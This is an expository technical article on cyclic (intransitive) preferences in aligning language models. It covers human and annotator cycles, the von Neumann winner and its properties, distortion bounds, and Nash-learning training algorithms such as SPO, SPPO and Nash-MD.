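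The researchers remove arrows before training because they treat cycles mainly as random errors. Their simulations show that the removed arrows are usually errors when a true order exists, but can't show that real judgements have such an order. They acknowledge that a judge may value several qualities at once, such as accuracy and creativity, and that their method could then remove genuine preferences.

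Cycles can also affect comparisons of whole models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of models on the AlpacaEval benchmark depends on which model all the others are compared against. This choice would matter much less if preferences were transitive. They got more reliable rankings by comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, so a scalar score was still a useful summary in this case.

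### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known experiment on individuals is in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who offered people choices between five gambles. The first had a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each of the next four had a slightly higher chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw each chance drawn as part of a circle, which made small differences hard to notice.

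Many people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance of winning when comparing the first gamble with the last, so their choices formed a cycle. Something similar could happen with responses if each is slightly better written but slightly less accurate than the one before. An annotator might ignore each small loss of accuracy and choose the better-written response, but still prefer the first response to the last.

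Tversky's results don't show how common such cycles are. He designed the gambles to produce them, and he selected eight of 18 students for the main experiment because their earlier choices had shown signs of intransitivity. The participants faced each pair 20 times and didn't always choose the same gamble, so he had to decide whether a pattern in their majority choices reflected a stable cyclic preference.

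Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that cyclic choices often don't show that a person's preferences are cyclic. They suppose that a person has a consistent ranking at every moment, but that the ranking changes over time. Someone who spends a third of the time with each of the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox (ABC, BCA and CAB) will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, without ever holding a cyclic preference.

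Changing rankings can explain only some cycles. Because any ranking agrees with at most two of the three arrows, a person whose ranking changes must satisfy

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2.$$

Changing rankings can explain the choices if each probability is 60%, for a total of 1.8, but not if each is 80%, for a total of 2.4. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the supposed examples of intransitivity were consistent with changing rankings.

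*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2022), by contrast, finds genuinely intransitive preferences in a substantial number of people, using response times as well as choices to separate noise from underlying preferences. People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, so response times contain information about the strength of a preference that the choices alone do not. Both studies could be right, because rankings that change over time can explain many cycles without explaining all of them. But these experiments mostly involve choices between gambles, so we can't infer from them how often annotators have cyclic preferences about long pieces of text.

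### Why one label per pair is not enough

The inequality for changing rankings also applies to groups. If annotators have consistent rankings and all judge the same three responses, the shares who agree with each arrow in a cycle can't add up to more than 200%. In the four-response example, the shares are 55%, 65% and 60%, which add up to 180%, so disagreement between annotators is enough to explain the cycle. A total clearly above 200% would show that some annotators' own judgements were inconsistent.

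This test needs several labels per pair, and many datasets have only one. If three responses are tied, so that each judgement is an independent coin flip, one label per pair produces a cycle 25% of the time. If the population instead has a real cycle, with two thirds of people supporting each preference in it, one label per pair from a different person each time produces a cycle 33% of the time, and one in nine of those cycles points the wrong way. A developer would need many sets of responses to tell these situations apart, and still couldn't tell which individual cycles were real.

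With 101 labels per pair, the real cycle would appear in the majorities more than 99.9% of the time, with margins of about a third of the votes. The tied responses would still produce a cycle 25% of the time, but its margins would usually be small. Collecting 101 labels for every pair in a set of nine responses would take 3,636 judgements, while the dynamic program would still find the best ranking in only 2,304 steps, so at this size learning what people prefer is harder than computing the ranking.

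## Can one choose well without ranking the responses at all?

A developer can choose a probability distribution over the responses instead of ranking them. If there is no Condorcet winner and no tie, every response loses to some other response. But there is always a distribution that at least ties with every response on average. This distribution is called the von Neumann winner, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

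### A game played with majority margins

Suppose two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first chooses a and the second chooses b, the first gains the majority margin m(a, b) and the second loses the same amount. If the margin is negative, the first loses and the second gains. The game is therefore zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same choices and payoffs.

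The players may choose at random. If the first draws a response from the distribution p and the second draws one from q, the first receives on average

$$M(p,q)=\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\,m(a,b).$$

A von Neumann winner is a distribution p for which M(p, q) is at least zero for every distribution q. Testing p against each single response is enough, because M(p, q) is a weighted average of those results. In Condorcet's three-annotator paradox, the von Neumann winner gives each response a probability of one third, like the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors.

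John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a distribution exists. It states that in a finite zero-sum game, a player who must announce a distribution first can secure as much as one who already knows the opponent's distribution:

$$\max_p\min_q M(p,q)=\min_q\max_p M(p,q).$$

A player who knows q can copy it and receive M(q, q) = 0, because m(a, b) and m(b, a) cancel out. The right-hand side is therefore at least 0. The left-hand side is too, so some p receives at least 0 against every q. No distribution can guarantee more than 0, because the opponent can also copy it.

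We can find p with a linear program:

$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a p(a)\,m(a,b)\ge v\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_a p(a)=1,\qquad p(a)\ge 0.$$

The largest possible v is 0, and any p that achieves it is a von Neumann winner.

### The solution of the four-response example

In the four-response example, the von Neumann winner gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3, C 1/6 and D 0. The table shows how much each part of this distribution contributes against each opponent:

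| Opponent | From A | From B | From C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2/3 | +2/3 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +10 | +2/3 | +2/3 | +11⅓ |

The distribution ties with A, B and C. It beats D by 11⅓ votes out of 20, so it wins about 78% of comparisons with D.

In a cycle of three responses, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here B beats C by 6, C beats A by 4 and A beats B by 2, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 6:4:2. A has the highest probability because only C beats it, and an opponent who chooses C risks losing to B by 6.

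### Why this is easy when ranking is hard

Unlike a ranking, which must contradict at least one arrow in every cycle, a distribution doesn't contradict any. Sorting the responses by probability doesn't necessarily give a Kemeny ranking, though. For the four responses here, it gives A, B, C, D, which contradicts 45 judgements, while the Kemeny ranking B, C, A, D contradicts 43.

The earlier linear program for rankings is also easy to solve, but its solution may place one response half above another, which no ranking can do. In the program for the von Neumann winner, the fractions are probabilities, so the developer can use them directly. This program is also much smaller. For 64 responses, it has 65 variables and 64 inequalities, plus the requirement that probabilities aren't negative, while the ranking program has 83,328 constraints to rule out three-cycles.

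Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs are solvable in polynomial time. Here, the time is polynomial in the number of responses on the developer's list. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can produce 10^500 sequences of 100 tokens, so nobody can list them all. A developer can instead solve the game for a sample of responses, or train the model towards the equilibrium without writing out the full table of margins.

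### One idea under several names

Voting theorists call the distribution a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) lists later rediscoveries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the name "von Neumann winner" to a 2015 paper by Miroslav Dudík and colleagues on dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which of them won. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies the same game to comparisons between AI agents.

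The definitions differ only in how they treat the size of each majority. Kreweras used only the direction, which would give A, B and C one third each in the four-response example. Fishburn also allowed other transformations of the margins, provided that reversing the sign of a margin reverses the sign of its transformed value. Cubing the margins, for instance, gives A 75%, B 22% and C 3%.

### Condorcet winners, duplicates and combined groups

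If a Condorcet winner exists, it receives all the probability, because any distribution that gives some probability to other responses loses to it on average and so can't be a von Neumann winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, when preferences have no ties, a response that receives all the probability must be a Condorcet winner. For such preferences, the solution therefore mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. It then mixes at least three, because a mixture of two would lose to whichever of them is preferred to the other.

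More generally, if every response in some group beats every response outside it, the von Neumann winner uses only responses from that group. This property is called Smith consistency. Suppose the winner gave some probability to responses outside the group. The von Neumann winner of the group alone would at least tie with the part of that mixture inside the group and would beat the part outside, so it would beat the whole mixture, which is impossible because no mixture beats a von Neumann winner.

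The von Neumann winner also never includes a response d if every annotator has a consistent ranking and they all prefer the same response a to d. Anyone who prefers d to a third response c also prefers a to c, so a does at least as well as d against every other response, and it beats d directly. If the mixture included d, it would tie with d on average and therefore lose to a, but a von Neumann winner never loses to any response. A linear reward model, by contrast, can rank d above a even when every annotator prefers a.

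Brandl and colleagues show that adding exact duplicates of a response doesn't change the other responses' probabilities in the von Neumann winner. If the developer adds two copies of C to the four-response example, A and B keep 1/2 and 1/3, and C and its copies share the remaining 1/6. Under Bradley–Terry training, the same copies would move B from second place to first. Removing D also changes the Bradley–Terry winner but not the von Neumann winner.

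If two groups of annotators have the same von Neumann winner, the combined group has it too, because its expected margin against every response is non-negative in each group and the groups' margins add. Brandl and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no deterministic rule has both this property and the one about duplicates. Among rules that may randomise, only the von Neumann winner satisfies the condition on combined groups together with a slightly stronger condition on duplicates, which also specifies how they share their probability. Their proof treats the annotators as fractions of a population. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to a finite number of annotators. The rule that cubes the margins handles duplicates correctly but fails the condition on combined groups.

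The solution is unique whenever the number of annotators is odd and everyone ranks all the responses. With an even number, ties can allow several solutions, but this is rare.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Comparisons show which response people prefer but not how strongly. A rule that sees only comparisons may therefore choose a response that gives people less satisfaction on average than another would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. They assume that each annotator i has a utility uᵢ(a) between 0 and 1 for every response a, and chooses a over b with probability

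$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(a)-u_i(b))\big).$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model for each individual, with utilities that may differ between people. The number η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If η is 1, an annotator picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73% of the time, and if η is 5, more than 99% of the time.

They define a rule's distortion as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case over all populations. With unlimited data, the von Neumann winner's distortion is

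$$F(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to η/2 when η is large. No rule can guarantee less if each annotator judges only one pair. Fully optimised Bradley–Terry training, which chooses the Borda winner, has a distortion of at least about η for large η and at most F(η)².

| η | von Neumann winner | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
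| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they contain less information about intensity. When η is small, a person with a strong preference chooses consistently and a person with a weak one often wavers. When η is very large, both always choose the response they prefer.

The proof for the von Neumann winner is short. An annotator with utilities u and v for two responses contributes an expected margin of g(u − v), where g(t) = 2σ(ηt) − 1. Between 0 and 1, the curve g lies below its tangent at 0, which has slope η/2. It lies above the straight line between its endpoints, which has slope s = 2σ(η) − 1. Applying the tangent when u ≥ v and the straight line when u < v gives

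$$g(u-v)\le\frac{\eta}{2}\,u-s\,v.$$

Let W be average utility, p the von Neumann winner, and p* the distribution that maximizes W. Since p doesn't lose to p*, averaging over annotators and responses gives 0 ≤ (η/2)W(p) − sW(p*). The ratio W(p*)/W(p) is therefore at most η/(2s), which equals F(η). For Bradley–Terry training, the proof must use the inequality twice, because a Borda score compares a response with the average opponent rather than directly with the best one.

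To prove that no rule does better, Gölz and colleagues describe a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. With η = 5 and many responses, about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others less than 0.01, a ratio of 2.53, but no rule can identify the special response from the comparisons. The absolute loss here is small, about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

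Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the loss is also smaller when people largely agree. Let R be the amount by which average utility would rise if everyone received their own favourite response instead of a draw from p*. Then the von Neumann winner satisfies

$$W(p)\ge W(p^*)-\big(F(\eta)-1\big)R.$$

If η is 5, the best distribution averages 0.80, and giving each person their favourite response would average 0.85, then the von Neumann winner must reach at least 0.72. The general bound guarantees only 0.32.

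Developers usually keep the trained policy close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if p and its opponents must stay within the same distance of the original and p* is the best policy within that distance. The copying argument still works because any permitted opponent is also a permitted choice for p.

Under this restriction, the distortion of Bradley–Terry training can grow exponentially with η. In a numerical version of the paper's example, η is 10 and one annotator in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The rest value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. If annotators compare a and b almost exclusively with c, b gets a higher reward than a because it wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with c, while a wins about 2.2. If the original model almost never produces c, the developer can effectively choose only between a and b. Training then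 picks b, although its average utility is only 1/500 of a's. The von Neumann winner under the same restriction favours a, because a wins 73% of direct comparisons with b.

### Random answers and missing scores

The guarantee holds on average over many draws, so a single draw can still disappoint most people. In the four-response example, the policy returns A half the time, even though 60% of annotators prefer C to A. Brandl and colleagues argue that people accept random choices more easily when decisions are frequent and the stakes are low, as in choosing the next song on an internet radio station. Language models already sample their responses, but someone who asks an important question once gets only one draw.

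How often this matters depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. Most of the 64-response samples that Hosseini and colleagues studied have a Condorcet winner, and the von Neumann winner is then that single response. In simulations by Brandl and colleagues, the solution used fewer than four responses on average, with up to 30 to choose from.

Another drawback is that the von Neumann winner doesn't score the responses it leaves out. If there is a Condorcet winner, the second-best response and the worst both have probability 0. A developer could score each response by its average margin against the von Neumann winner. In the example, D would score −11⅓, but A, B and C would all score 0, because the von Neumann winner ties with every response it uses. A developer who needs to grade new responses or filter a dataset therefore needs an additional method.

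The method also requires a single preference between each pair. Suppose everyone finds response a more helpful than response b, but b more honest than a, and the developer wants a distribution that never loses on either quality. No distribution does this, because any that sometimes returns b loses to a on helpfulness, and any that sometimes returns a loses to b on honesty. A player who knows the opponent's distribution, however, could copy it and tie on both qualities, so the order of play matters and the minimax theorem no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues address this with a different solution concept, in which the opponent also chooses the quality on which to compare the responses but is penalized for moving far from the original model.

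### Close contests and near-duplicates

A tiny change in preferences can move all the probability from one response to another. With only two responses, A and B, A gets all the probability if 50.1% of annotators prefer it, but B gets it all if that figure falls to 49.9%.

Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can therefore matter even though exact duplicates don't. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, and the developer adds a slightly reworded B that 50.1% prefer to both A and the original B. All the probability then moves from A to the new version. This can happen however similar the two versions of B are, if the vote between A and B is close enough. When the original solution is unique, a close enough copy changes the other responses' probabilities only slightly, but it can still take all the probability of the response it resembles.

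One remedy is to penalise concentrated distributions. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty to the game when comparing AI agents, and shows that the solution is then always unique and changes at most in proportion to changes in the margins. With two responses, margins expressed as shares and a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, the solution gives each response a probability equal to the share of annotators who prefer it, so a 51–49 split gives 51% and 49%. But this distribution loses slightly to the majority's choice, so the developer gives up part of the original guarantee.

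### Probabilities that don't match opinions

Liu and colleagues argue that mixing responses can preserve minority preferences, because the trained model doesn't collapse to a single answer. But the probabilities don't follow the size of each group. In the four-response example, 45% of annotators rank B first, 35% rank C first and only 20% rank A first, but A has the highest probability. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, even if 49% of the population prefers other responses.

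Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a condition called population-proportional alignment. It requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Both the von Neumann winner and fully optimised Bradley–Terry training fail this condition, however small the fraction.

They also point out that a response can lose probability when people like it more. In the four-response example, suppose an annotator who ranks the responses B, A, D, C moves A to the top. A's margin over B rises from 2 to 4 and no other margin changes, but A's probability falls from 1/2 to 3/7. C gains probability because it beats A and now faces less competition from B.

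Picking an annotator at random and returning that person's favourite would reproduce the first-choice shares exactly, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to determine those shares. If half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet nobody in the first population ranks B first, and half of the second does. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons, and choose a policy that gives each response a probability in line with them.

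A developer who knows something about the users can also give different groups different distributions. Suppose half the users value only one answer and half value only another. Any single distribution then has an average utility of 1/2, but giving each group its own answer raises the average to 1. Brodkey and colleagues train such a policy for groups that may overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, they divided the average utility of each group's best single distribution by the average utility the group received. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same von Neumann winner.

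## How is a language model trained toward a von Neumann winner?

A linear program can find the von Neumann winner of a short list of responses, but nobody can list everything a language model might write. Developers instead have the model generate responses, compare them, and make the winners more likely. Repeating this takes far more comparisons than people can supply, so a second network, the preference model, makes the comparisons in place of the annotators.

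### Preference models that can represent cycles

A reward model reads one response and returns a score. A preference model reads a prompt with two responses, a and b, and returns an estimate of P(a ≻ b). The simplest design puts both responses into one input and can represent any cycle because it makes a separate prediction for each pair. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) that comparing K responses this way takes on the order of K² predictions, and that the prediction can depend on which response comes first.

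*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes another advantage of preference models over reward models. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best-fitting preference model gives the true P(a ≻ b) however often each pair appears in the data. A Bradley–Terry reward depends on those frequencies whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. With limited data, a preference model is still less accurate on kinds of responses it has rarely seen.

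The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces, avoids the K² predictions by giving each response a short list of numbers. In the smallest version, response a gets two numbers, v₁(a) and v₂(a), and

$$s(a,b)=v_1(a)\,v_2(b)-v_2(a)\,v_1(b),\qquad P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(s(a,b)\big).$$

Swapping a and b reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If v₂ is 1 for every response, s(a, b) is v₁(a) − v₁(b), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If each response's pair of numbers is instead a point on a circle of radius 1, s(a, b) is the sine of the angle from a to b. With A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 70% to 30%. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to older work that generalised von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory to allow cycles.

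One circle can't represent the four-response example. Each response beats exactly those within the half-circle ahead of it, so A, B and C, which all beat D, must lie in the half-circle behind D. But responses within one half-circle can't form a cycle, and A, B and C do. More circles help, and n responses never need more than n circles. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single response.

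Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary reward:

$$s(a,b)=r(a)-r(b)+c(a,b),$$

where c is a General Preference Model score. In the example, the circle can represent the cycle among A, B and C while a low reward puts D below all three. The cyclic part still has a fixed size, so it can't fit every pattern of preferences among a large number of responses.

### The training objective and what its penalty changes

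Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed, treats training as a game between two policies, π and π′. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a response drawn from π wins against one drawn from π′. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

Here μ is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, μ) is the average of ln(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the policies are equal and grows as they differ more. τ sets the strength of the penalty. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner.

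The penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the preference model is likely to be accurate. Munos and colleagues also prove that it makes the equilibrium unique. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the condition it satisfies, which in the notation used here is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big).$$

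The right-hand side resembles the policy from ordinary RLHF, with the win rate against the policy itself in place of a reward. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero. In the four-response example, if the reference policy gives every response 25%, the equilibria are:

| τ | A | B | C | D | Highest win rate of any response against this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
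| 1 | 28% | 26% | 25% | 21% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 38% | 25% | 4% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 37% | 16% | about 0% | 50.3% |
| no penalty | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% | 50% |

A penalised equilibrium can therefore lose to some responses, and the order of the probabilities can change. No response y can beat it more often than ½ + τ ln(1/μ(y)), because the gain from always answering y would otherwise exceed the penalty. This limit is useful for four responses but not for long texts. If the reference policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, ln(1/μ(y)) is about 69. Even with τ at 0.01, the limit is above 100%, so the objective alone doesn't stop such a response from winning every comparison.

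### Why the latest policy can go round in circles

The most obvious training method, repeatedly switching to the response that does best against the current policy, can cycle forever. In the four-response example, C does best against A, B against C, and A against B, so the policy runs A → C → B → A without end. Averaging over the cycle doesn't produce a von Neumann winner either, because it gives each of the three responses one third, and B wins 53% of comparisons with that mixture.

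The multiplicative-weights method changes the policy gradually. In each round t,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big),$$

where η is the learning rate. Starting from 25% each, the responses A, B, C and D win 61%, 54%, 51% and 34% of comparisons with the current policy. If η is 1, their new probabilities are 28%, 26%, 25% and 21%. D keeps shrinking because it loses to all the others. The other three take turns: C gains when A is common, B gains when C is common, and A gains when B is common.

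The policy itself doesn't converge. Once D is negligible, the von Neumann winner ties with every mixture of A, B and C, so training doesn't move the policy towards it. The policy's KL divergence from the von Neumann winner then stays the same or grows, and with small steps the policy circles the winner at a nearly constant distance.

The average of all the policies does approach the von Neumann winner. Taking logarithms of the update and adding them up over T rounds gives, for every response y,

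$$P(y\succ\bar\pi_T)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\frac{\ln(1/\pi_1(y))}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8},$$

where π̄_T is the average policy. A response that kept beating the policies would have grown until its probability exceeded 1, which is impossible. For the four responses, 10,000 rounds with η at 0.033 guarantee that nothing wins more than 50.8% of comparisons with the average.

The bound depends on the starting probability π₁(y), so it is weaker for language models. For the 100-token response above, reducing the bound to five percentage points takes about 14,000 rounds, and each round requires generating new responses and training the model again.

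### Self-play with one policy

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two-player game needs only one model. Using two would double the memory and make training less stable. The second model would also be redundant if it started as a copy of the first, because each gains from a comparison exactly what the other would gain in its place. The two would therefore receive the same feedback, make the same updates and stay equal.

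Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) samples several responses from the current policy and uses each one's win rate against the others as its reward. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy, and SPO recomputes the rewards from new samples. Unlike a fixed scalar reward, this reward changes with the policy, so C gets a higher reward when the model mostly answers A than when it mostly answers B.

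The theorem behind SPO covers any no-regret update rule, such as multiplicative weights. The average payoff of a no-regret rule eventually matches that of the best fixed choice. If the regret after T rounds is Reg(T), the average policy is within 2 Reg(T)/T of a von Neumann winner. The proof assumes that the set of available policies is convex, so any average of two policies is also available.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a similar method, SPPO, for language models. They turn the multiplicative-weights update into a regression problem. After sampling K responses per prompt and comparing all pairs with the preference model, they train the next policy to minimise the average of

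$$\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\big[P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\big]\Big)^2.$$

SPPO sets a separate target for each response. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. If η is 5 and a response wins 70%, its target is ln(π/π_t) = 1, so its probability should rise by a factor of about 2.7. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that implicitly fits a Bradley–Terry reward, trains only the difference between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, so it can widen that difference by making the loser less likely without making the winner more likely.

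Wu and colleagues prove that the average SPPO policy approaches the von Neumann winner at a rate of 1/√T if a policy in the model's class can meet every round's targets exactly. The proof uses the exact normalising constant, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1, but the formula above replaces its logarithm with η/2. In the first round of the example with η = 1, the approximate targets add up to 100.5%, so no policy can meet them all. The discrepancy is small here but can grow with η.

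SPPO also has no penalty that ties the policy to the original model. *RSPO* (2025) warns that after several rounds the policy can drift to responses that the preference model judges inaccurately, and adds such a penalty. Huang and colleagues instead change the game during training, starting SPPO with the reward part of the hybrid model and adding the cyclic part once the policy has learned the broad differences in quality.

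*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) covers tasks with many steps, where each choice affects the next. Wang, Liu and Jin reduce the search for a von Neumann winner to a game that existing algorithms can solve, with a simpler reduction if preferences depend only on the final state. Writing a response token by token fits this simpler case, because the final state is the finished text. However, their efficient algorithms work with a manageable table of states or a linear model of them, and a language model can write far too many partial texts to fit in such a table.

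### Methods whose latest policy converges

If a convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, a developer relying on it would have to store every past version of the language model and pick one at random for each prompt. Under last-iterate convergence, the newest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so the developer can delete the older ones.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, achieves this for the penalised game. In each round it first mixes the current policy with the reference policy, then applies a multiplicative-weights update against that mixture:

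$$\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta_t\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta_t P(y\succ\pi_t^{\mu})\big).$$

The pull towards μ damps the circling. If π* is the penalised equilibrium, each round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_t)+2\eta_t^2.$$

The first term shrinks the distance by a fixed proportion, and the second is the error from taking a step of finite size. With learning rates that fall as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). A weaker penalty (a smaller τ) brings the target closer to the von Neumann winner but makes the bound fall more slowly. If τ is 0.1, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds.

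Optimistic multiplicative weights can converge without a penalty. It predicts the next round's win rates by assuming that the latest change will continue:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta\big[2P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

If C's win rate is falling because the policy has begun to favour B, the update uses a win rate for C below the current one. The policy then changes direction earlier and spirals inwards.

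Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that the latest policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game. After an initial period, a bound on the policy's KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round. The main assumption is that some equilibrium has full support, so it gives every response a positive probability.

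The assumption fails in the four-response example because D has zero equilibrium probability. If we remove D, the assumption holds and the theorem improves on an earlier one by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues, which requires a unique equilibrium. The earlier bound on the initial period contains a factor of n^(4/ε), where n is the number of responses and ε is the smallest equilibrium probability. For A, B and C, that factor is 3^24, or about 280 billion. The new bound replaces it with 1/ε⁶, which is about 47,000. Both bounds have further factors that depend on the game.

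The full example has a unique equilibrium, so the earlier theorem still covers it, but with the slower bound. Full support is implausible for a real language model, because it would require even a string of random characters to appear in some equilibrium. It also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Chen and colleagues also cite a result that, across zero-sum games in general, the latest policy of this kind of algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly, even if each player has only two choices.

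| Algorithm | What converges | Where it converges | Speed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | average policy | von Neumann winner | that of the update rule | convex set of policies |
| SPPO | average policy | von Neumann winner | 1/√T | exact regression in each round |
| Nash-MD | latest policy | penalised equilibrium | 1/T | a free probability for every response |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | latest policy | von Neumann winner | linear, after an initial period | an equilibrium with full support |

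### What a neural network takes away

All four guarantees apply to a policy whose probabilities a developer can set exactly, as in a table. A neural network computes its probabilities from shared weights, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to other prompts. The update formula then describes a target, and a limited number of training steps on sampled responses only moves the network towards it.

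Averaging policies is different from averaging weights. As the two-weight network described earlier shows, averaging the weights of two identical policies can produce a different policy. SPO's convexity assumption therefore fails for networks of a fixed design. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-EMA, which plays against a policy whose weights are a moving average of past weights, but they describe this only as an approximation to playing against a mixture of past policies.

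Nash-MD loses its guarantee in another way. Finding the normalising constant of its mixture would mean adding up over all possible responses, so implementations mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time. This generally gives a different distribution over whole responses. The practical algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, draws y from the current network π_θ and y′ from a mixture, then follows the policy gradient

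$$\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\,\Big(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12-\tau\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big).$$

The method makes y more likely if the preference model favours it over y′ by more than the penalty. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that 0 means pure self-play and 1 means playing only against the reference policy. At 1 the opponent is fixed, so the method maximises the win rate against it instead of looking for an equilibrium.

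Some implementations depart further from their theory. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) derives a loss for approaching the equilibrium, but Wu and colleagues point out that its practical version trains with the DPO loss. In all these cases, the theory gives a reason to expect improvement but no bound on how far the finished model is from a von Neumann winner. Even a perfect algorithm would find the equilibrium of the preference model's judgements, which can differ from people's.

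### Computing the equilibrium when the user asks

A developer can avoid training by solving a small game for each prompt. Hosseini and colleagues' version, Best-of-Nash, samples N responses from a model, has a preference model compare every pair, and solves a linear program for the sample's von Neumann winner, which is a probability distribution over the responses. It then draws the answer from that distribution. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it doesn't approximate the winner with a neural policy. A second version, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with self-play updates on the same N responses and returns the average of the resulting distributions.

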